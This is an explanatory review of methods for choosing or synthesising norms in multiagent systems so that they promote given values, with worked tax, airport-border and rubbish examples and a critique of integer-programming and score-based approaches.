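# Choosing norms by optimisation so that they promote given values

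## What does it mean to choose norms that serve values?

In research on multiagent systems (groups of programs, robots or people that act in a shared environment), a norm is a rule that a designer or authority imposes on the agents. It obliges, forbids or permits an action, or puts a price on it. Choosing norms by optimisation means stating a value, such as equality or safety, in a form a computer can measure, then having the computer search for the rules that promote it most.

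Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, simulated a society of 200 agents with unequal wealth, ten of whom always tried to evade their taxes. In every round the agents paid a share of their wealth into a common fund, the fund grew by 5%, and the money went back to five wealth groups in set proportions. A search program looked for the tax rates, repayment shares, policing and fines that would make this society as equal as possible. It found tax rates of 20, 29, 26, 35 and 27%, from the poorest fifth to the richest, with a 44% chance of catching an evader in each round and a fine rate of 61% on top of the tax due. On a scale from -1 (complete inequality) to +1 (complete equality), the society scored 0.95 on average after ten rounds, whereas it would have stayed at 0.34 without any rules.

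This schedule taxes the second-richest group at a higher rate than the richest, which a tax expert would be unlikely to propose, and Montes and Sierra warn that the model is not a reliable picture of tax policy. The example is interesting because the designers chose the form of the rules and a measure of equality, and the search then found the rates.

### Agents, norms and values

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) defines an agent as anything that has a state and takes actions that move it from one state to another. By this definition, robots, trading programs and taxpayers are all agents.

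Researchers write norms down in different ways. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) builds a norm from an operator (obligation, prohibition or permission), a description of the agents it addresses, and an action. One example obliges visitors at an airport border to fill in a form. A parametric norm also has adjustable quantities, like the tax rates above. The norms in force together make up a norm system. "Norm" can also mean a convention, a habit that spreads through a population without anyone decreeing it, but the methods described here deal with decreed rules.

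Regimented norms leave agents no way to disobey. They are often easy to implement on a digital platform. For example, an auction site can refuse bids after closing time. Other norms are enforced through detection and sanctions, so an agent can break them but risks being punished. Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the extreme case of a sanctioned norm, in which the probability of detection reaches 1. This is convenient but imprecise, since an agent that is certain to be caught may still profit from breaking the rule if the fine is small. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, instead distinguish hard constraints, which make an action unavailable, from soft constraints, which attach a penalty to it but leave the choice to the agent.

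Montes and Sierra follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as abstract beliefs about desirable goals that hold across situations and serve as standards of judgment. What a value means in practice depends on the setting. Equality may mean a narrow spread of wealth in tax policy and an even split of the chores between partners at home. In this line of work, the designer therefore has to define the value for the setting before the search begins, using a value function that grades every state of the system from -1 (the state strongly opposes the value) to +1 (it strongly promotes it). For equality in the tax model, the function is $1 - 2G$, where $G$ is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for perfect inequality. The score of 0.95 therefore corresponds to an average Gini index of about 0.025, against 0.33 at the start.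 The method doesn't check whether the Gini index captures what people mean by equality, so the designer has to decide that.

### Why regulate the agents rather than redesign them?

Much research instead builds values into the agents themselves, by making values part of how an agent picks its plans. This requires access to the agents' inner workings, which the host of an online marketplace rarely has, because other people write the trading programs and may replace them overnight. But the host does control which actions the platform accepts, what they cost and what follows from them. Montes and Sierra give this as their reason for working with norms.

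The argument is limited because a host who cannot look inside the agents must still assume something about their behaviour to predict what a norm will do. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to vary with the mix of agents in the society. Their tax model avoids this difficulty by fixing the agents' behaviour, so that 190 always pay and ten always try not to.

Shoham and Tennenholtz had faced the same situation with robots. A project at Stanford planned to fill a building with 100 or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single person could program them all, and if the robots had to negotiate at every encounter, they would do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" that every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. For example, if each robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots cannot collide head-on and do not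 need to negotiate.

Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that the choice of law matters a great deal for robots moving on a grid of $n$ by $n$ points. One law prevents collisions by sending all the robots along a single winding tour through every point, but a robot may then have to travel round the whole grid, about $n^2$ steps, to reach the point next to it. A more elaborate law lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid. A trip that would take a lone robot $n$ steps then takes roughly $3n$ at most, if there are few robots for the size of the grid and they can see their immediate neighbours. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that finding a useful law automatically is, in general, NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large instance.

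They designed their laws in advance, from a full description of the system, which is of little help when agents come and go. In 2013 *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, by Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, presented IRON, a program that writes norms while the system runs. When cars collide in the paper's traffic scenario, IRON compares the scene just before the crash with the crash itself and creates a norm for such situations, such as an obligation to stop when a car on the left is heading across one's path. It then tracks whether each norm prevents collisions and whether the cars could do without it, discards norms that fail, and merges narrow norms into broader ones where possible. IRON still found effective norms when cars violated them at rates of up to 50%.

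All of this work aimed at coordination. In *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) observed that researchers had judged norm systems by their simplicity, compactness, stability or liberality, but to their knowledge never by the moral values the norms support. They added values as a criterion. They had in mind both software and human lawmaking, for example through Madrid's portal, which then held more than two thousand proposals from citizens. Serramia and colleagues developed this approach further a year later, and Montes and Sierra afterwards turned to simulated outcomes.

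These methods take the values as given, whereas Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, would try to influence them as well as refine the norms. They describe a system as in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values align. They point out that no equilibrium is permanent, because members join and leave and both values and norms evolve, so the work of keeping them aligned has to continue. Trying to influence people's values is more contentious than setting a tax rate.

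### States, actions and paths

Comparing norms by computer requires a model of the world, which usually lists the states the system can be in, the actions open to the agents and the transitions that lead from one state to another. A state describes the whole system at one moment; in the tax model, it lists the wealth and wealth group of all 200 agents. An action is a joint action, covering what every agent does in that step. A transition $(s, a, s')$ means that joint action $a$ can take the system from state $s$ to state $s'$. A path is a chain of transitions from a starting state, and its last state is the outcome.

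Norms change the transitions in the model. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, illustrate this with a payday. Without taxes, receiving a salary changes a person's money from $x$ to $x + \text{salary}$. Under a 20% income tax, the same event leads to a different state, $x + 0.8 \times \text{salary}$. Montes and Sierra describe norms as only removing transitions, but in their model this has much the same effect. Agents in their unregulated society may exchange money in any way they like, so the transfers that the tax schedule prescribes are already possible, and the schedule rules out the alternatives.

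An example from Huang and colleagues shows how removing transitions affects paths. A producer makes one unit of a good at a time, and two consumers keep asking for it. Without a norm, there is a path on which the producer serves the first consumer for ever and the second gets nothing. A norm that forbids serving the first consumer whenever both are asking removes that path, but leaves one on which the first consumer is never served. No norm that depends only on the current state can guarantee both consumers a turn. A norm with memory can oblige the producer to alternate, so that every remaining path serves both. Deciding whether a suitable norm system exists is NP-complete for norms without memory and EXPTIME-complete for norms with memory, which means that the worst cases with memory provably take exponential time.

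### The optimisation problem

With paths and a value function in hand, Montes and Sierra can define how well a norm system $N$ serves a value $v$. Its alignment is the expected grade of the outcome:

$$\text{Algn}(N, v) = \mathbb{E}\left[f_v(\text{out}(P_N))\right]$$

Here $P_N$ is a random path that the norms allow, $\text{out}(P_N)$ is its last state, and $f_v$ is the value function. The formula uses an expectation because the path depends partly on chance, for example on which evaders the authorities catch. In practice one simulates many paths of a fixed length and averages the grades of their last states.

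Sierra and colleagues had earlier defined alignment as the average change in preference from one state to the next, over all transitions of all paths. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates that definition and gives a driving example with an odd result. A norm of always driving slowly scores 0 for safety, because a car that starts safe and stays safe never improves, while a norm of driving fast when safe scores about -0.22.

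The general problem is then to find

$$N^* = \arg\max_{N \in \mathcal{N}} \text{Algn}(N, V)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the search space, meaning all the norm systems under consideration, and $V$ is the set of values to promote. If $V$ holds more than one value, the designer must also say how to combine their grades.

The search space depends on whether the task is selection or synthesis. In norm selection, it consists of the subsets of a ready-made list of norms. The airport example has five candidates: let all passengers cross freely, make all of them register their passports, make all of them fill in a form, require the form only from locals, or require it only from visitors. These give 32 subsets, few enough to check by hand, but each further candidate doubles the number, and forty candidates give about a trillion. Many subsets are useless because they contain norms that conflict or duplicate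 each other. Serramia and colleagues record such relations in a structure they call a norm net.

In Montes and Sierra's version of norm synthesis, the designer fixes the form of the rules and a search sets their numerical parameters. The tax model has twelve parameters: five tax rates, five repayment shares, the chance of catching evaders and the fine. The search cannot try every combination, because a tax rate can take any value between 0 and 1. The norms do not conflict, because each governs a different aspect of a transition.

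The two tasks overlap, because selecting norms from a list can be treated as setting an on/off parameter for each candidate, which Montes and Sierra's method allows. In practice, though, selection returns only rules that somebody has already written down, while setting parameters can produce a tax rate that nobody proposed but never a new kind of rule. IRON can produce a wider range of norms than either, since it builds them from a grammar of conditions and actions.

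### Two views of what makes a norm serve a value

Serramia and colleagues relate a norm to a value when the norm's goal promotes or demotes that value, so whether a norm serves a value depends on its content. Someone reads the norm, judges its purpose, and gives it a promotion score, which the optimiser takes as an input. A duty to register passports might score well for security and badly for privacy. The optimiser uses the total of these scores in place of alignment, and the computation needs no model of how the agents behave.

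Montes and Sierra hold that only a norm's outcomes can show whether it supports a value. They simulate a society with the norm in place and grade the result. They call this view consequentialist, and they call the alternative, which scores a norm by what it aims at, deontological. The names come from the ethical theories that judge acts by their results and by duties, respectively. The second label fits only loosely, because scoring a norm's aim is not a claim about duty.

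A fine on tax evaders shows how the views can lead to different judgements. If fairness means that cheats should not prosper, the content of the rule favours fairness. Yet under the equality schedule described at the start, which has a 61% fine rate, most evaders end up as the richest members of the society. Scoring the fine alone would miss this, because the result depends on the other norms in force and on where the money goes.

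A simulation's results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated society resembles the real one and the value function captures the value people have in mind. An airport authority may not have a reliable enough model of its passengers, in which case an expert's score may be the best figure it can get.

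## How does integer programming pick the best set of norms?

Scoring each norm separately does not settle which norms to adopt together, because some conflict or overlap and the authority may not be able to afford all the rest. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues turned this choice into an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Serramia and colleagues extended the program to norms that harm some values while supporting others, and tested how large a problem commercial software could solve.

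### The norm net

A norm net consists of the candidate norms and three relations between pairs of them: exclusivity, substitutability and generalisation. Someone who knows the domain has to list the related pairs.

Exclusive norms are incompatible. At the airport border, free crossing for everyone excludes both passport registration for everyone and a form for everyone because, as Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues explain, an authority cannot demand an action from passengers and also let them walk through. Substitutable norms do the same job. The authority can learn who has crossed by registering passports or by collecting forms, so it needs only one of these norms. A norm generalises another if it covers everything the other covers. For example, requiring a form from everyone generalises requiring one from locals and requiring one from visitors.

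If norm A can replace B and B can replace C, then A and C also count as interchangeable. Generalisation can span several levels, and a norm's ancestors are all the norms above it. A norm system is sound if it contains no exclusive pair, no interchangeable pair, and no norm together with one of its ancestors.

### Constraints and objective

Let $x_i$ be 1 if the authority adopts norm $i$ and 0 otherwise. Soundness then becomes a set of inequalities of the form

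$$x_i + x_j \le 1,$$

one for each pair of norms that are exclusive, interchangeable, or ancestor and descendant. A second family of constraints concerns a norm's children, meaning the norms it directly generalises. The authority may not adopt all of them at once:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{Children}(i)} x_j \le |\text{Children}(i)| - 1 \quad \text{for every norm } i \text{ that has children.}$$

A form for locals plus a form for visitors amounts to a form for everyone, so this constraint forbids choosing both specific norms and leaves the general norm to be used instead. The constraint assumes that the listed children together cover everything the parent covers. If they don't, it forbids a combination that is not redundant. If a parent has only one listed child, it forbids that child altogether.

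Finally, norm $i$ has a cost $c_i$, and the total must stay within a budget $b$:

$$\sum_i c_i x_i \le b.$$

Costs can include political trouble as well as money, provided someone can quantify it. An authority that already has norms in force can add them to the net and either treat them as fixed or let the program drop them.

Among the norm systems that satisfy these constraints, the program looks for the one that maximises

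$$\frac{w_r}{R_{\max}}\sum_i r_i x_i \;+\; w_c\left(y - \frac{1}{b}\sum_i c_i x_i\right) \;+\; \frac{w_v}{V_{\max}}\sum_i u_i x_i .$$

The weights $w_r$, $w_c$ and $w_v$ add up to 1 and represent how much the authority cares about representation, low cost and support for values.

Representation, $r_i$, measures how many of the proposed norms a norm stands for. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues offer two ways of computing it. In the first, a norm counts for itself and everything below it, so the form for everyone has a representation of 3 and is the best system on this criterion alone. In the second, a general norm counts for 1 and its children share that 1 between them. Four different pairs of norms then tie for first place, and the form for everyone is no longer selected. Dividing by $R_{\max}$, the total representation of all norms that have no ancestor, puts the term on a scale comparable with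 the others.

In the cost term, $y$ is 1 if the system contains at least one norm and 0 if it is empty. Two further inequalities, $y \le \sum_i x_i \le My$ with $M$ larger than the number of norms, enforce this. Without $y$, the empty system would receive the full reward for costing nothing. But including $y$ biases the program towards regulating, because an authority that adopts no norms scores 0, while one that adopts a single norm with no cost receives the whole of $w_c$.

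The last term is the sum of the value scores $u_i$ of the adopted norms, divided by $V_{\max}$, the sum of the scores of all candidate norms.

Later versions are simpler. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021), a doctoral thesis that continues this work, keeps only the exclusivity and generalisation constraints. It drops substitutability, representation, cost and the constraint on children, and maximises the summed value scores alone. It also excludes every norm whose score is zero or negative. This rule only affects norms that score exactly zero, because removing a norm never breaks a constraint and so maximisation already leaves out those with negative scores. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same two constraints.

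### From ranked values to numbers

The authority usually starts with an order of preference, such as free movement before safety, and the program needs numbers. The 2017 version assumes a complete ranking without ties, $v_1$ to $v_m$ from most to least preferred, and sets

$$u(v_i) = 1 + \sum_{k>i} u(v_k).$$

Weights double with each step up the ranking, so three values get 4, 2 and 1. Each value outweighs all the lower ones combined. A norm's score is the sum of the weights of the values it promotes.

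The 2018 version adds degrees of promotion, so a norm promotes or demotes each value at a rate between -1 (total demotion) and +1 (total promotion). The norm's score is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by the weight of its value. *Ethics in norm decision making* (Serramia, 2018) justifies using degrees by noting that a permit to build in a park harms ecology, but less than a permit to cut down a large forest does. The next section discusses where these rates come from.

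This version also accepts a partial order, in which the authority may rank some values equally or decline to compare them. The order becomes a graph with an arrow from each value to the values immediately below it. For values ranked equally, a coin toss decides the direction of the arrow. The weight is then

$$u(v_i) = \epsilon_i + \sum_{v_j \text{ immediately below } v_i} u(v_j),$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A value always weighs more than those below it. If the authority has not compared two values, chance decides which weighs more, and so two runs on the same input can recommend different norms.

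The new formula also weakens the ranking. With three values in a chain, the top value weighs $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_3$ and the other two together weigh $\epsilon_2 + 2\epsilon_3$. The top value outweighs them only if $\epsilon_1$ exceeds $\epsilon_3$, which has an even chance of happening if all the numbers come from the same distribution. Serramia Amoros returned to doubling, with equal weights for values of equal rank and no random numbers.

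An example in the thesis shows how much the ranking of values can change the best norm system. In it, pedestrians find rubbish in their path. If civility ranks above timeliness, the best system forbids them to throw the rubbish aside and permits them to carry it to a bin. If timeliness ranks above civility, it obliges them to throw the rubbish aside. If the two rank equally, it permits them to throw it aside when nobody is in danger of being hit.

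### The border example by hand

The table below sets up the airport problem. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues invented the costs, set a budget of 5, and counted representation in the first of the two ways above. The promotion rates are illustrative. Free movement ranks above safety, so the value score is the rate for safety plus twice the rate for free movement.

| Norm | Representation | Cost | Free movement | Safety | Value score |
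|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free crossing for all | 1 | 0 | +1.0 | -1.0 | 1.0 |
| Passport registration for all | 1 | 2 | -0.2 | +0.8 | 0.4 |
| Form for all | 3 | 5 | -0.4 | +0.9 | 0.1 |
| Form for locals | 1 | 2 | -0.1 | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| Form for visitors | 1 | 2 | -0.1 | +0.6 | 0.4 |

A form for everyone rules out each of the other four norms, so it can only be chosen alone. Without it, the authority can choose free crossing, registration or neither, and separately a form for locals, a form for visitors or neither. That gives nine combinations. Adding the form for everyone makes ten permitted systems out of 32 subsets, none with more than two norms. The definition of soundness alone would allow 13, but the constraint on children removes the three that include both the form for locals and the form for visitors.

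Suppose the authority puts half the weight on values and a quarter each on representation and cost. $R_{\max}$ is 5 and $V_{\max}$ is 2, so a non-empty system with representation $R$, cost $C$ and value score $V$ gets $0.25 \cdot R/5 + 0.25\,(1 - C/5) + 0.5 \cdot V/2$.

| Norm system | R | C | V | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free crossing | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.550 |
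| Registration | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.300 |
| Form for all | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| Form for locals | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| Form for visitors | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.300 |
| Free crossing, form for locals | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.525 |
| Free crossing, form for visitors | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | **0.600** |
| Registration, form for locals | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Registration, form for visitors | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.350 |

The winning set of norms lets everyone cross freely and requires visitors to fill in a form. Its lead over free crossing alone depends on the weights. The two sets tie when each criterion has a weight of one third, and free crossing alone scores higher if any more weight shifts to low cost.

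The winning system is also contradictory, because free crossing means crossing without any additional action, and filling in a form is an additional action. Serramia and colleagues give free crossing with a form for locals as their example of a sound norm system. Such a system counts as sound because soundness depends only on the listed conflicts, and the list includes the conflict between free crossing and the form for everyone but not the conflicts between free crossing and the two narrower forms. Adding the two missing pairs leaves eight systems, and the best is the one that contains only free crossing.

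A norm's children do not always share its conflicts, so the software would sometimes add wrong pairs if it passed those conflicts down automatically. For example, a rule letting visitors cross freely conflicts with a rule requiring a form from everyone, but not with one requiring a form from locals.

The published 2018 example has a different fault. It gives free crossing a rate of +1 for free movement and -1 for safety, gives the other four norms the opposite rates, and considers only values. Free crossing then has a positive score and every other norm a negative one, so the best system is free crossing alone. Serramia and colleagues instead report free crossing with a form for locals or for visitors, which was correct in the 2017 version, where norms could only promote values. The five scores also add up to a negative number, so $V_{\max}$ is negative, and dividing by it reverses the ranking.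 As written, the program would pick registration with one of the narrower forms, the systems that most harm the preferred value. Setting $V_{\max}$ to the sum of the absolute scores would correct the ranking.

### How hard is the problem?

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that finding the best norm system is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems mentioned earlier. The proof uses the problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph, which is known to be NP-hard. An independent set is a set of points with no edge between any two of them. The proof turns any graph into a norm problem by creating a norm for each point and an exclusive pair for each edge, and giving every norm a representation of 1. The sound norm systems are then exactly the independent sets, and the system with the most representation is the largest independent set. A fast method for choosing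 norms would therefore also solve the graph problem quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for that problem. The same argument works for values if all norms have the same positive score.

The only difficulty is finding the best system, since the empty system is always permitted. When the computer has to write the norm itself, even deciding whether a suitable one exists can be hard. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) start from recordings of agents' behaviour, each labelled good or bad, and look for a single norm that the agents break in every bad recording and in no good one. For example, if collisions only happen at high speed, a ban on speeding would do. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest change to an existing prohibition that achieves the same. In *Synthesizing Social Laws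 with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) prove NP-completeness for social laws that allow or forbid an action depending on what groups of agents could bring about.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many practical instances are much easier. To avoid checking every subset, solvers first let the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem quick to solve. Suppose the airport authority only wants as many norms as possible. Setting all five variables to one half satisfies every pairwise constraint and gives a total of 2.5, the highest that fractional values allow. Since a norm system must contain a whole number of norms, this gives an upper bound of two, and the solver can stop once it finds a permitted pair. When the bound is higher than the total for the best system found so far, the solver picks a variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another,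 and computes a new bound for each. It discards any branch whose bound is no better than the best system found so far.

Serramia and colleagues ran CPLEX, a commercial solver, on 27,000 randomly generated problems with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms, using an ordinary PC. They varied the number of exclusive pairs, the budget, and the height and width of the generalisation trees. At first, they left values out. The hardest settings took about 1.6 seconds on average for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000.

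The best predictor of running time was the ratio of generalisation pairs to exclusive pairs. When there were many generalisations, the solver finished almost at once, because adopting the norm at the top of a tree rules out every norm below it. Running times rose steeply as the ratio approached zero, and problems with no generalisations were the hardest. A larger budget slowed the solver slightly.

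Adding values to these hardest problems had little effect on solving time. With 5,000 norms, the median time was 199 seconds without values and 227 seconds with random links between norms and values. It was about 191 seconds when a fifth of the norms supported the most preferred values and the rest supported the least preferred, because the solver could soon discard the weaker norms. All promotion rates in these tests were +1, so the tests did not cover problems in which norms demote values.

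The 2021 experiments are less encouraging. Serramia Amoros scattered relations at random over pairs of norms instead of arranging them in trees. With 500 norms, most problems still took under a second, but some took ten seconds or more, and the hardest were those in which about 10% of all pairs were related. At that density there are many constraints to check, but too few to rule out many systems. In a harder class of problems, where few pairs were related and half of the relations were conflicts, the time grew exponentially with the number of norms, and the solver exceeded its one-hour limit beyond 3,000 norms. Easier problems with 5,000 norms took less than ten seconds.

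Computing time is probably a minor obstacle for the uses the researchers have in mind. Serramia and colleagues point to Parlement et Citoyens, a French website for public participation in lawmaking, which had collected 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017, a number well within the solver's range. But 1,411 proposals form almost a million pairs, and someone would have to decide which of them conflict or overlap. The airport example has only ten pairs and still contains a mistake in how they are related. Serramia and colleagues list the automatic discovery of relations as future work.

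### What sums of scores leave out

The program adds up a separate score for each norm, so it doesn't account for the combined effects of norms, except through constraints that forbid certain pairs.

Suppose free crossing would cause so much trouble with neighbouring countries that its cost rises to 6, above the budget. The best remaining system in the table is passport registration for everyone plus a form for visitors, with an objective of 0.350. But the norm net lists registration as a substitute for the form, which suggests that the form adds no safety once visitors have registered. The program still counts the form's contribution to safety. Without that contribution, the pair's value score would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 and its objective to 0.200, below the 0.300 for registration alone.

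Adding up the scores of individual norms can also undervalue norms that depend on each other. For example, a duty to fill in a form and an officer's duty to read it do little or nothing for safety unless both are carried out. An expert who scores each duty in isolation may reasonably give both a score near zero, and the program will then leave out a useful pair.

Serramia and colleagues prove that their scores are responsive, meaning that replacing a norm with a higher-scoring one gives a higher-scoring system, whatever the other norms are. This follows directly from defining a system's score as the sum of its norms' scores. Responsiveness is reasonable when norms work independently, but mistaken when the replacement duplicates a norm already in the system.

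An integer program can include interactions between pairs of norms. For norms $i$ and $j$, one adds a variable $z_{ij}$ and the constraints $z_{ij} \le x_i$, $z_{ij} \le x_j$ and $z_{ij} \ge x_i + x_j - 1$, which make $z_{ij}$ equal 1 exactly when both norms are in the system. One then adds $q_{ij} z_{ij}$ to the objective, where $q_{ij}$ is the gain or loss from having both. In the border example, a value of -0.6 for registration and the visitors' form would correct the double counting. The program stays linear, but someone has to supply a value for each interaction. Forty norms have 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and an expert who finds it hard to score one norm is unlikely to do better with combinations of three.

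The alternative is to evaluate the system as a whole. In *Optimal Social Laws* (2010), Ågotnes and Wooldridge let the designer assign weights to several objectives, each a logical formula about how the system may behave, and a cost to restricting the agents. The best law has the greatest benefit after subtracting costs, and they also find it with an integer program. Each formula is true or false of the system that remains after all the restrictions, so the benefits reflect the restrictions' combined effect. The method requires a complete model of the system's states and transitions, and the border authority's scores were meant to avoid the need for one. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) recasts the design of such laws as a procurement auction, for settings in which the agents act strategically.

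Under the transition-based definition that Barez and Torr restate, a norm's score can change depending on which other norms are already in place, whereas a fixed promotion score stays the same. Once the joint outcomes of the norms are available, Shapley values can divide the credit among them, as a later section explains.

Even when norms do not interact, adding up scores favours quantity. With three values weighted 4, 2 and 1, five norms that each fully promote only the least important value outscore one norm that fully promotes the most important, by 5 to 4. If the five are incompatible with the one, the program picks the five. Serramia Amoros regards this as a serious defect. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, attribute it to utilities being additive, so they expect the same problem wherever people select things by adding up value scores. To avoid it,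 they prefer to rank norms without giving them numbers.

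## Where do the value scores come from, and can norms be chosen without them?

The integer programs described above take promotion scores as given. Montes and Sierra object that Serramia and colleagues feed these scores to the optimiser "without further justification". Nobody explains why passport registration should earn 0.8 for safety rather than 0.3, and the score does not depend on what happens once the norm is in force. One remedy is to compute the scores from simpler judgements. Another is to drop them and use only a ranking of the values.

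### Judging actions instead of norms

Serramia Amoros's 2021 thesis had already set out a way to derive the scores before the objection appeared in print, and Serramia and colleagues published a version of it in *Encoding Ethics* in 2023. They concede that researchers often use promotion scores but rarely define them mathematically. They start from the idea in moral philosophy that whether a norm promotes a value depends on what the norm does to an action and on how good or bad that action is with respect to the value.

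For each value $v$ and action $a$, someone supplies two numbers between -1 and +1. The first, $\alpha_v^+(a)$, grades how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the second, $\alpha_v^-(a)$, how praiseworthy it is to omit it. Negative numbers stand for blame. An action cannot be praiseworthy both to perform and to omit, or blameworthy both ways, so the two numbers must satisfy

$$\alpha_v^+(a)\cdot\alpha_v^-(a)\le 0.$$

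Otherwise they are independent. Picking up a stranger's litter can be praiseworthy although leaving it there is no fault.

Serramia and colleagues then set conditions on any rule that turns these judgements into promotion scores. The score may depend only on the type of norm (obligation, permission or prohibition) and on the two judgements. The scores for obliging and permitting the same action must not have opposite signs, and the score for prohibiting it must not have the same sign as either. If performing and omitting the action are both neutral, every norm about it must score zero. If performing it is praiseworthy, obliging or permitting it must not harm the value, and prohibiting it must not help. If performing it is blameworthy, obliging or permitting it must not help the value, prohibiting it must not harm the value, and obliging it must be at least as harmful as permitting it.

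Many formulas meet these conditions. The one they propose is linear:

$$p_v(\text{oblige } a) = \frac{\alpha_v^+(a)-\alpha_v^-(a)}{2}$$

A prohibition gets the obligation's score with the opposite sign, and a permission gets a fraction $\gamma$ of the obligation's score, where the decision-maker picks $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

They apply it to the earlier example of pedestrians who find rubbish in their path. Civility has a weight of 2, timeliness has a weight of 1, and $\gamma$ is 1.

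| Norm | Civility: perform, omit | Timeliness: perform, omit | Civility score | Timeliness score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to clean up rubbish in one's way | 0.8, 0 | -0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | -0.5 | **0.3** |
| Duty to clean up all rubbish in sight | 1, 0 | -1, 1 | 0.5 | -1 | 0 |
| Permission to kick rubbish aside | -1, 1 | 1, -1 | -1 | 1 | -1 |

The three norms exclude or duplicate one another, so the program picks only one, the duty to clean up what is in one's way. Cleaning up everything in sight has the highest possible civility, but the duty to do it scores only 0.5 for civility because failing to do it is not a fault.

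The choice of $\gamma$ matters because, with $\gamma = 1$, permitting people to pick up litter promotes civility as much as obliging them to, even if they were already free to do so.

### A test on European survey data

The only test in the 2023 paper uses 2017 data for Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic from the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes. Serramia and colleagues considered two values, religion and permissiveness, and four candidate norms: permitting or prohibiting adoption by homosexual couples, and permitting or prohibiting justified divorce.

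They split each country's respondents into those who called religion important in their lives and those who did not. They used the two groups' shares of the sample as the weights of religion and permissiveness. For the judgements, they took each group's answers on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and on whether divorce can be justified, and rescaled them to run from -1 to +1. The survey has no questions about omitting these actions, so they assumed that omitting an action has the opposite grade to performing it.

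| Country | Weight of religion | Weight of permissiveness | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 0.72 | 0.28 | -0.62 | -0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The program therefore recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because when the weights are the groups' shares of the sample and the judgements are the groups' average answers, the weighted sum is the average answer of everyone in the sample. The program permits whatever the average respondent approves of, and it would give the same advice whichever two values the groups stood for. The Albanian figures also show a problem with using a group's opinions as a measure of what a value supports. Non-religious Albanians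 disapproved of both actions on average, so permissiveness counts against permitting them. Serramia and colleagues read this as a national difference in what the value means. A simpler explanation is that non-religious people do not necessarily care much about permissiveness.

### What is left of the objection

The formula removes some of the arbitrariness. An expert can no longer declare that permitting and prohibiting the same action both promote safety, and anyone who disputes a score can trace it to two judgements about an action. Researchers can also survey people about actions, as the European data show. But somebody still has to justify the judgements used as inputs.

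The other half of the objection, that only outcomes can show whether a norm supports a value, remains unanswered. Under the first required condition, a norm's score can depend only on the type of norm and the judgements on the action, so compliance, policing and the other norms in force can't affect it. For example, a duty to clean up rubbish gets the same score for civility whether everyone obeys it or everyone ignores it.

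Serramia and colleagues acknowledge a further risk, that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value at all.

### Ranking norms without scores

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, had already tried to do without such numbers. They argue that converting qualitative opinions into figures invites errors and bias. In their method, the decision-maker ranks the values, with ties allowed, and answers yes or no to whether each norm promotes each value. The norm net is the same as before. Montes and Sierra make the same objection to this method, and it applies because the yes-or-no answers also come without a derivation.

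The 2020 paper illustrates the method with a larger version of the airport border example. Free crossing for all promotes free movement. Six other norms promote safety: showing an identity card, showing a passport, passing a security check, and three versions of filling in a customs form, which apply to everyone, to foreigners only and to locals only. Free crossing excludes all six, including the two narrower customs norms, so this net avoids the mistake in the earlier example. The identity card and the passport are substitutes. Free movement ranks above safety.

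The method first ranks the sets of norms in the same order as the values they support, so the set containing only free crossing ranks above the set of six safety norms.

Next it ranks the individual norms with lex-cel (short for lexicographic excellence), a social choice method that Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti published in 2019. Lex-cel counts how many sets in the top rank contain a given norm, then how many in the second rank do, and so on. It ranks norms by the first count and uses each later count only to break ties that remain. Free crossing has the counts (1, 0) and each safety norm has (0, 1), so free crossing comes first and the other six tie for second place.

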